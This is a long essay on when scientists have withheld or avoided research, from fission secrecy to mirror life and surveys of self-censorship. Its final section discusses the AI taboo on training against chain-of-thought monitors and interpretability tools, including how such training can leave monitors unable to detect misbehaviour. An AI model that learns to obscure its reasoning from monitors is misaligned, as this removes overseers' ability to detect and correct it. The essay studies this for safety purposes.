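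Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee on publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send the committee papers on fission before printing them. Its members circulated the papers by post, let harmless ones through and restricted the rest to a small group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

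But the lack of publications was itself a sign of secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were working in secret on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. Flerov had also helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and no American had responded. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, who counted this lack of response among the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

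Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to intelligence reports about the British and American projects, which began to arrive soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. People who cite Flerov as proof that secrecy backfires leave out these reports. Open publication had also helped. The *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had cited recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Flerov could infer from the missing articles that a project existed, but not how well graphite worked.

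The US government took over the bomb project and the secrecy around it in 1942. In 1946 the army said it wanted to release information that wouldn't endanger national security (statement reproduced in APS News, 2024). Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had already started from the official report on the bomb in the autumn of 1945 and worked out as much of the missing physics as they could (Physics Today, 2012).

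### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the 1970s, biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources, often different species, but did not restrict publication. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over this work to a summer course in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, mentioned a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz gave it up, and Berg was later persuaded to hold off too.

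Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger, and they didn't ask anyone to withhold a paper.

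The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause in recombinant DNA research the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria, in some cases so weak that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

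Yi is less impressed by the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and the biotechnology company Genentech followed in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

A rule based on aims would probably have allowed Mertz's experiment, since she wanted to learn how a tumour virus works. The pause covered such experiments because it specified what people could put into bacteria, whatever they hoped to learn. This suited the danger, which was that living things might escape from a laboratory, not that people might misuse published results. The nearest equivalent in AI is a pause on training certain models while researchers go on publishing. It would do little about a published method that makes any model more capable, and no single funder has as much power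 over AI research as the NIH had over biology.

### Cryptography, 1977 to 1981

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles behind modern encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had dominated the field in the United States. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency accepted that the two men had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified.

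The following July an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. A Stanford lawyer thought Hellman could legally present new results at a conference in October, but warned that Hellman himself would have to serve any jail sentence. Hellman gave the talks while the two students who had worked with him stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

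Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, seems to have sought a law to restrict cryptography research, without success. The export rules were a weak alternative because the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that using them to stop people from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). So Inman turned to voluntary review. A group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's lawyer proposed that authors send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. Authors could appeal against the agency's advice or ignore it.

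One member, George Davida, dissented, partly because he thought it hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. The NSA had the same difficulty when it approved a grant to Ron Rivest. Rivest used the money to develop RSA, which came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

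Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) reports that the agency had handled about 46 papers by 1982. The agency saw a risk to national security in two and settled both cases with the authors. Accounts of what happened afterwards conflict. Pierce judged that the system had failed because researchers were ignoring it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says the system was still in effect and had led to few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

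Forty-six is a respectable number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, so Pierce's verdict was probably too harsh. But cooperating was easy because the NSA almost never objected, and the record doesn't show what authors would have done if it had tried to stop a major paper. The agency worried about this, and expected such a "blockbuster" to become more likely as more people entered the field. Wallerstein also points out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency that understood their papers. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) expresses doubt that the scheme would suit other fields.

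IBM kept a dangerous result secret for longer. Its engineers designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 they knew of a powerful code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis and had strengthened the cipher against it. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM let the government publish the whole cipher but, after talks with the NSA, kept the reasons for its design secret. Explaining them would have revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers. Outside researchers published the method in 1990.

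This was the reverse of the split norm, because IBM's cipher was public but the understanding behind it was secret. The secrecy lasted about 16 years but damaged trust. Many people suspected that the unexplained parts of the cipher hid a deliberate weakness, when in fact they made it stronger. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because the NSA had asked IBM to shorten the cipher's key, the secret number that an attacker has to guess, from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the 56-bit key was 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one.

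Inman later changed his mind. Foreign use of encryption grew more slowly than he had feared, while weak security at American companies became a danger in itself. He told Stanford Magazine that today he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Hellman turned out to be right about the need for public cryptography. He would still have done most of what he did, but he regretted listening to his ego instead of working out what was right.

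### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to find out whether the virus could evolve to spread among people and which changes health officials should watch for.

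The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. Its advice wasn't binding, and the editors wanted officials to find a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. Officials didn't manage this in time, because it was difficult to decide who qualified and because laws on exports and freedom of information limited how the papers could be shared.

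In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clearer that Fouchier's virus hadn't killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and members had heard more about how the findings could help track the virus in nature. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

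The attempt to redact the papers lasted about three months. A separate pause on the experiments was more successful. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and they kept the pause going for a year while governments wrote new rules. Few laboratories had the sealed facilities that the experiments required, so a small group of signatories could include most of the researchers able to do them.

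Fouchier and Kawaoka built a more dangerous virus to understand a natural one, which makes it very hard to separate creating a danger from studying one. The same problem arises when evaluators elicit a dangerous ability from an AI model to show that it exists.

### Mirror life, from 2024

Many molecules of life have a "handedness" and, like a glove, don't match their mirror image. Amino acids in nature are almost all left-handed and sugars right-handed, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

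In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and released a technical report of about 300 pages on the danger. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells. Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, escape their natural predators and survive existing antibiotics, according to a summary by the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

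The scientists published details of the danger because they wanted to stop the research. They had to convince colleagues and funders, and a vague warning would have convinced few of them. Publicity can also attract readers who want to cause harm, which Bostrom called an attention hazard, but such readers can't do much yet. Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts expect the technical problems to take another 10 to 30 years to solve. The same openness would be far riskier if any good laboratory could do the work soon.

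As of 2026 the restriction is a widely supported norm, not a law. A 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. ECOticias reports that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for work aimed at making mirror organisms. Governments have done less. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady regrets that there was no immediate moratorium. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations on where to set limits.

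The agreement is also incomplete. SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) names Ting Zhu as the only leading researcher in the field who didn't sign the call for a moratorium. Even people who agree about mirror life itself disagree about the research that could lead to it. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but some of the research on them could bring a mirror cell closer. At the end of 2025, scientists warned that other kinds of biological research might accidentally make mirror life possible.

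### Did a line between understanding and building hold?

In fission research, dangerous results came from work meant to understand nature. Fermi and Anderson were measuring a property of carbon, and the Berkeley physicists were studying new elements. Under a norm of publishing whatever helped people understand nature, both results would have been published, along with much else that Breit's committee held back. In AI, the closest match to the carbon measurement is an interpretability finding that shows rivals which of two designs will work, since it could save them from a long and expensive mistake.

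The line held better for recombinant DNA and has held so far for mirror life. In both cases the danger came from an organism, so biologists could refuse to make it and still publish what they learned. AI developers can likewise refuse to train or release a model, and publishing evidence that a model is dangerous is much like what the mirror-life scientists did. But the comparison fails for training methods, because a method is information that anyone who reads it can apply to their own model.

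The number of people who could repeat the work seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of knowledge. In March 1939 only two teams were running the crucial neutron experiment, yet one refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold results. For a 50% chance that *n* independent groups all stay silent, each must stay silent with probability 0.5^(1/*n*), which is 71% for two groups, 98.3% for 40 and 99.93% for 1,000.

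The flu pause and the cryptography review each involved a few dozen people, whereas the three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 12,000 papers in 2026. Breit could also rely on editors because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, but AI researchers can quickly post their own work online. Two master's students released their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

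These numbers overstate the difficulty for one kind of research. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so few groups could discover a method whose value appears only at that scale, much as few could make discoveries about fission in 1940. Secrecy is most likely to work for such methods. Even so, the American physicists shared a fear of one particular enemy, which AI companies lack. Lawrence accepted censorship while German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. The companies mostly fear one another, and each may suspect that a rival's call for restraint is a way of getting ahead.

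Szilard told the government committee that young physicists who hadn't yet made a name for themselves shouldn't have to give up publishing without compensation, and he suggested supplementing their salaries. AI companies already pay their researchers very well whether or not they publish. Universities can seldom do the same for their students, who would therefore give up much more than company researchers under a norm of withholding results.

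## How informal research taboos form and change

In each of those five cases, somebody asked scientists to hold back, and historians can read the requests. Other decisions not to do research leave no record. A scientist thinks of a study, imagines the trouble it would cause and does something else. An informal taboo, an unwritten rule that people enforce through reputation rather than law, works largely through decisions like this.

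Sociologists study informal rules against research under the term "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. Philosophers had already written about knowledge that requires unacceptable methods, such as the Nazis' experiments on human beings, and knowledge that would give people powers they think belong to God. They tended to assume that the forbidden topics were obvious to everyone and did not change. Kempner, Merz and Bosk thought these topics varied between fields and kept changing, so in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011) they looked at how working scientists learn what not to study.

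### Forty-one interviews

Joanna Kempner's team first planned a survey to count how often scientists avoid a topic. But in ten trial interviews, few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research, so the team switched to longer conversations in which the interviewer could explain and follow up. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner interviewed 41 academics, nearly all by telephone, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) published the first results in *Science*, and the 2011 paper gives a fuller account.

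The team chose six fields that often touch on controversial subjects. For most of them, it picked names at random from the staff lists of the ten top-ranked American universities. It found drug and alcohol researchers through a database of federal grants. It approached 95 people, reached 76 and interviewed 41, a response rate of 43%. The interviewees were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six industrial psychologists, six neuroscientists and one computer scientist. The team had wanted computer scientists because some of their work, such as encryption, matters to national security. Because it interviewed only one, the study applies to AI by analogy at best.

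Each interview ended with four statements. The figures are percentages of the 41 respondents.

| Statement | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth whatever its ethical, legal or social implications | 2 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 41 |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how | 12 | 24 | 7 | 34 | 22 |
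| A journal should reject a paper if its authors collected the data unethically | 5 | 5 | 2 | 22 | 66 |
| A journal should reject a paper if its results would clash with society's norms | 71 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Most respondents would restrict methods but not conclusions. Only two of the 41 wanted journals to reject a paper because its results clashed with society's norms. The scientists' stated views are much like those of people who want all AI research published.

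Nearly half of respondents felt constrained by formal rules, such as government regulations, but respondents felt informal limits more. 39% said that they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish research because it went against their discipline's accepted views. The constraint they cited most often was the expectation of punishment.

The 39% is 16 people. Even if the whole sample had been random, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, and the team deliberately chose controversial fields. Respondents also counted their colleagues' decisions, which they may have known only from gossip. The study could also have missed some taboos, because Kempner interviewed successful people at leading universities, not those whom a taboo had driven out of research, and because nobody can report avoiding a question that never occurred to them. The interviews are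 much better evidence of how taboos work than of how common they are.

### Cautionary tales

Respondents had mostly learned the boundaries from stories about people who crossed them. Some stories were famous, such as those about Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, or *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on intelligence, which caused a furious argument about race. Others were known only within a department or a small field, but respondents described them as just as powerful.

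One drug and alcohol researcher thought it unwise for scientists in the United States to study controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink moderately. Scientists in other countries often did such studies, but an American colleague had lost state funding over one and left the field, and hardly anyone in the United States now attempted them.

Another researcher avoided studying a treatment that gives cocaine users vouchers for drug-free urine samples. The researcher believed that the treatment worked very well but that the public would never accept it. When Kempner asked, the researcher could point to no event that suggested this, only an "intuitive sense" and a mental picture of the story on the front page of the local newspaper. Somebody gets into trouble, colleagues retell the story, and eventually people feel the boundary as common sense without remembering how it got there.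 By then, the taboo can persist without anyone else getting into trouble.

Boundaries that form in this way reflect where earlier attacks happened, which may have little to do with where the danger is. They also lead researchers to avoid work that falls within the boundaries. An activist accused one psychologist of "murderous behavior" because an anonymous survey couldn't identify people with HIV who had unsafe sex. The university and the local police supported the psychologist, who still began asking about past incidents, which researchers have less of a duty to report.

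RLHF has become a cautionary tale among people who worry that safety research will advance capabilities, and the tale can discourage young researchers from similar work whether or not RLHF's critics are right.

Some unwritten rules do reflect how dangerous the research is. One respondent told Kempner that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." Within ten years, Fouchier and Kawaoka had made H5N1 flu spread through the air between ferrets. Many of their colleagues were alarmed, even though strictly speaking the virus had become more transmissible, not more virulent. Because the rule was unwritten, there was no text to settle whether this work broke it.

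### Knowledge and its uses

Many respondents reconciled free inquiry with its risks by separating knowledge from what people do with it. A microbiologist described doing very basic research to learn how things work. A sociologist saw the job as finding out what something does, and thought it was up to other people how they used the information.

Kempner and colleagues point out that sociologists of science have found it hard to separate knowledge from its uses. The scientists they interviewed also found this hard when they discussed particular cases. A researcher who studied HIV carefully explained every finding about risky sex, in case a legislator with an agenda misused it. A neuroscientist said that people who study sexual orientation worry their work could be used to support centres that treat homosexuality as a disease.

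The split norm for AI depends on a similar distinction. The interviews don't rule this distinction out, and an explanation of one small circuit is further from a product than a new training method is. But scientists seem to use the distinction mainly to defend their field in general, then drop it when they can picture a particular reader doing harm. An interpretability researcher who has never worked with engineers may not be able to picture that reader.

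### Questions that companies dislike

Industrial psychologists need employers' permission to study people at work. One wanted to ask job applicants what they thought of a company's selection process. The company objected, and the psychologist dropped the questions to get access and have something to publish. One of the psychologist's students wanted to write her thesis on sexual harassment, but she changed the subject after struggling to find an organisation that would allow the study. Organisations were probably reluctant because the answers could have become evidence in a lawsuit.

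In these cases the companies influenced the research just by controlling access. Researchers' affection for the groups that give them data can also influence their work. Kempner told CBS News' *Scientific Method* in 2005 that researchers often come to like these groups, and that some had withheld findings that undermined them.

AI evaluators are in a similar position. The 2026 dispute over evaluators' reports concerned redactions, which leave a visible gap, unlike questions that an evaluator drops in advance. Evaluators could reveal these omissions by publishing a list of what they originally asked to study, including requests the company refused.

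### When politicians attack research grants

Kempner next studied scientists who had all faced the same threat. In July 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The proposal lost by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, and a staff member then sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all and withdrew no money.

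For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and surveyed all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied. Half had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from grant proposals. "I do not study sex workers," one wrote, "I study 'women at risk'." About a quarter went further and reframed or dropped studies. Four changed jobs, including one who left academic research. About a tenth felt proud to have been on the list and more determined to finish their work, but they also censored themselves.

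A much larger conflict began in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and federal agencies started cancelling grants. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson surveyed 280 scientists, including some computer scientists, from 131 American universities. Techdirt republished their work as *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. One exact figure in the table comes from SciOPS, the Arizona State University programme that ran the survey.

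| What scientists reported doing | After the 2003 attack (82 people) | Since January 2025 (280 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing words in proposals | 51% | 55% |
| Reframing studies or topics | 7% | almost half |
| Dropping studies or topics | 17% | more than a third |

The surveys used different questions and samples, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The strong reaction in 2025 is unsurprising, since the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants that year. It is more surprising that half of Kempner's group changed their wording after an attack in which nobody lost a grant. Kempner does not claim that the attack caused this, because respondents were recalling events from years before. The sample could also be biased in either direction, since three people refused to take part for fear of a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk.

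Self-censorship can also spread beyond what a rule covers. By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that 29% of surveyed researchers in those states had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. Computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists to say this, though that estimate is imprecise. Mathematicians were much less likely to say so. Fewer than 3% of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

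Relabeling research is the easiest way to obey a taboo, and it makes the research harder to track. The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). The NSF approved fewer such grants, but scientists had also started to write "extreme weather" instead, so we can't tell from the count how much research stopped. A norm against publishing capabilities research would also tempt authors to relabel their work. They could present a cheaper training method as a study of how models learn, and a tally based on titles and abstracts, like the conference count described earlier, would then show a shift away from capabilities research that hadn't happened.

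### Protective motives

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that much of the censorship in science comes from scientists themselves, who usually mean well. They define censorship as an attempt to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor scientific quality. A scientist may want to protect the public, a vulnerable group or a colleague's career. For example, a supervisor may prevent research from happening by warning a student, out of kindness, off a topic that could damage the student's career. They cite a survey of American university teachers in which 34% said that peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research.

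Such censorship is hard to prove because ordinary rejection looks the same. In one experiment, university ethics boards received proposals that differed only in the group whose treatment the study would test. The boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than one of discrimination against women or minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but didn't apply them consistently. A similar experiment could test AI conferences by describing the same result as interpretability in one submission and as capabilities in another.

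The paper is mainly an argument, though it cites evidence, and many of its authors had already taken a side. Heterodox Academy (2023), a group that campaigns for open inquiry in universities, counted 24 of its members among the 39 authors. Their claim that censorship is increasing may still be right, but it needs support from people with less at stake.

Cory Clark, the lead author, also led a survey that tested how silence affects a field, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024). The team first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. In late 2021 they put ten of these to psychology professors at 133 universities. One was that gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering. Professors rated from 0 to 100 how likely each conclusion was to be true and how reluctant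 they would be to share their view at work.

On every one of the ten, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false. For nine of them, those who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to speak. (The exception was that universities discriminate against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant.) This can make a field look more united than it is. If a fraction *p* of researchers hold a view, and they speak up with probability *u* while everyone else does so with probability *v*, then the share of speakers who hold the view is

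*pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*).

Suppose half the field holds a view, but only 40% of those people will say so, compared with 80% of their opponents. A listener will then hear the view from a third of the speakers.

A taboo can outlast the support for it. On average, professors rated their risk of being ostracised for sharing their views at 55 out of 100, but their own support for ostracising the author of a taboo conclusion averaged only 15. The two scales measure different things, and a few hostile colleagues can make life miserable even if most are tolerant. Clark and colleagues suggest that a vocal minority may be intimidating a silent majority. Tenured professors, who are very hard to dismiss, censored themselves as much as untenured ones. They mostly feared for their standing among their peers, which tenure doesn't protect. Interviewed for Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science*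 (2023), Clark likewise stressed how much scientists care about status within their community.

This suggests that reputation strongly influences people, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes, as Conjecture did, to protect dangerous AI research by reputation alone. But concern for reputation discourages whatever colleagues dislike, whether or not it is harmful.

The professors also said how certain it should be that a social science finding will cause harm before anyone suppresses it.

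| Required evidence of harm | Share of professors |
|---|---|
| Never suppress findings | 41.5% |
| Evidence that suppression is the only way to avoid the harm | 33.6% |
| Clear evidence | 18.0% |
| Suggestive evidence | 1.7% |
| Harm seems likely | 4.3% |
| Harm seems possible | 1.0% |

Only about one in ten of the professors Clark's team invited took part, and people who resent suppression may have been more willing to answer. The participants were also thinking of harms such as prejudice, not weapons. Clark, Jussim and colleagues accept that scientists may reasonably weigh the danger before publishing if the harm is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, such as nuclear war, pandemics and other existential catastrophes. A tested recipe for a virus would meet that standard, but spillover from an interpretability paper probably would not, because even people who fear an extreme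 outcome can't yet demonstrate how much one paper contributes to it.

### How taboos change

A microbiologist told Kempner that "nobody in their right mind" would propose to study the genetics of race, mistaking a local and temporary rule for a permanent one. Kempner and colleagues noted in a footnote that the prediction was wrong, since scientists were actively interested in the subject by the time the paper came out.

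Part of the taboo survived. Clark and colleagues' interviewees in 2021 still named genetic explanations of group differences, such as differences in intelligence, as the most taboo conclusions in their field. Scientists apparently became freer to study human genetic variation but remained wary of using it to explain differences between groups. This is only a plausible reading, because the people in these studies came from different disciplines.

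Taboos can also return. In a 1948 survey, 17% of male and 25% of female clinical psychologists wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour censored. Sex research later became respectable enough for the NIH to fund, but politicians attacked it again in 2003, a reversal that had little to do with scientists' opinions.

Outsiders sometimes persuade scientists that a limit is right, so a limit scientists first followed to avoid trouble can become a standard they would defend. Several of Kempner's respondents feared animal rights activists, and one chose not to work on primates because of them. But a neuroscientist said that discussions with activists had changed how researchers everywhere treat animals, and that people had become much more careful.

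Younger researchers may change the rules too. In surveys from the United States, Britain and Canada that Clark, Jussim and colleagues cite, 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings, compared with 9% to 25% of academics. If the students keep these views, universities will become less tolerant as the students replace their teachers. But their views may soften once they have their own careers to protect.

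AI is a young, fast-growing field, so its unwritten rules, such as the taboo some researchers want on using interpretability tools to train models, have had little time to become established. A large influx of newcomers could weaken a rule because they never learned why it exists.

### Who decides

Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia, who has written about forbidden knowledge since the 1990s, told CBS News that a profession needs norms and some self-regulation, but that researchers shouldn't have to fear repercussions for work they think is legitimate. Self-regulation and fear are hard to separate in practice, because a profession has little besides disapproval to enforce an informal norm.

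In 1999 Johnson made the more basic argument that debates about forbidding knowledge rest on two mistaken assumptions. They assume a judge who knows what every discovery will lead to, but the people who make real decisions know only part of what matters. They also treat science as a neutral search for truth that limits would interrupt, but people already choose which knowledge to produce, according to their interests and values. Johnson concluded that arguing over what to forbid distracts from who makes those choices and how, and that paying more attention to choosing directions for science would resolve the question of limits.

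The argument applies well to AI because a publication norm applies only after somebody has decided to do the research, and companies now make many of those decisions. Kempner's respondents often said that scientists, not politicians, should judge which research is too dangerous. In AI, those scientists can be company employees, who may not be free to publish even if they want to.

The last step of Johnson's argument is harder to accept, because choosing research directions better wouldn't prevent surprises like Louis Turner's paper on plutonium. Even if a society had chosen its research fairly, somebody would still have had to decide what to do with that manuscript.

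## Whether AI researchers have kept a taboo of their own

AI researchers have a taboo on training a model against the tools that people use to inspect it. Such training can make a tool unreliable, so that a clean result no longer shows that the model is behaving well. The taboo's short history is almost all in writing, whereas most of the taboos that Kempner's respondents described had no clear beginning.

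The rule covers how developers train models, not what they publish. But arguments over it soon turn to whether anyone should study the technique or write about it, so the rule gives some idea of how a publication norm might fare among the same people.

### From a warning to a name

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," a line quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). By 2025 researchers could test this on reasoning models, which write out their working, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misconduct. In March 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a little training against such a monitor produced a more capable and better-behaved model, but that more training made the monitor unreliable. OpenAI advised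 developers not to apply strong training pressure of this kind directly to the reasoning of leading models.

Mowshowitz's post about the experiment helped to spread the name "the most forbidden technique" and made OpenAI's advice much stricter. OpenAI's advice concerned strong, direct pressure on written reasoning, while Mowshowitz's rule covers every interpretability technique and any amount of pressure. Under this rule, developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model got there. Mowshowitz also counted indirect effects, such as when developers repair a flaw that the monitor found and so change the next model. Taken literally, the rule would leave developers hardly able to act on what a monitor found, and Mowshowitz admitted that complete avoidance is very hard.

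### The position paper of July 2025

Four months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) published a milder paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its 41 authors, among them Hendrycks, Dafoe, Nanda and Pachocki, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Korbak and colleagues thought written reasoning was worth protecting because models need it. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down, so on hard tasks the text serves as its working memory. By default, people can read that text. It doesn't contain everything that influences an answer, and Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring it only as an addition to other safety measures.

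Korbak and colleagues asked developers to devise tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. Developers would publish the scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They thought a developer might be justified in training on the reasoning if this greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only a little, so they were not proposing an absolute ban. They also warned that an unconditional promise not to train on the reasoning could rule out useful safety work.

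They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could spot problems and report them, but a company that shows the reasoning to the public comes under pressure to train the model to make it look respectable. The reasoning then becomes less useful to the people who monitor it. This is an unusual argument against openness, because the danger comes from how the company responds to having an audience rather than from readers learning something harmful.

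OpenAI has acted on the request for tests and published scores. In December 2025, its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests. OpenAI later released data and code so that other developers could report scores on the same tests, though some of them rely on private data. It also added results to the system cards of several existing models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

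### Goodfire's proposal

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire openly proposed using interpretability to shape training, which the taboo forbids. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers now train models largely by guesswork. They train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what the model learns along the way. Goodfire wants to find out what each example would teach a model and then choose which lessons the model keeps, an approach it calls "intentional design".

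In Goodfire's example, a developer trains a model on mathematics written in pirate style. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the change that each training example would make to the model into parts with labels such as "mathematics" and "pirate speech". The developer could then keep the mathematics part and discard the pirate speech.

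Such labels would also let people correct a model in plain language. An ordinary training signal may be a single score, whereas an expert can explain what was wrong with an answer, and software could match that explanation to the relevant parts of the model. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a set of written principles would check every step of training and decide what the model being trained should learn from it.

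Goodfire expects intentional design to make models safer and to let them learn from fewer examples. It is therefore both alignment and capabilities research, and any spillover from interpretability into capabilities would be deliberate.

Goodfire's first evidence concerned hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Goodfire trained a probe to recognise them from a model's internal activity and used the probe's outputs as rewards in reinforcement learning. The probe ran on a copy of the model whose weights were kept fixed. Goodfire reports that this worked well at removing hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training. It was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The essay gives no figure for the drop in false statements.

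This result counts against Mowshowitz's prediction that such training quickly ruins the tool. But it concerns a single behaviour, which people can check without a probe by looking up the facts. The taboo matters most for behaviour that people have no other way to check.

There, it is hard to know whether a tool still works. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of its tasks and the tool notices a fraction *r* of those cases. The tool will then flag a fraction

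*f* = *mr*

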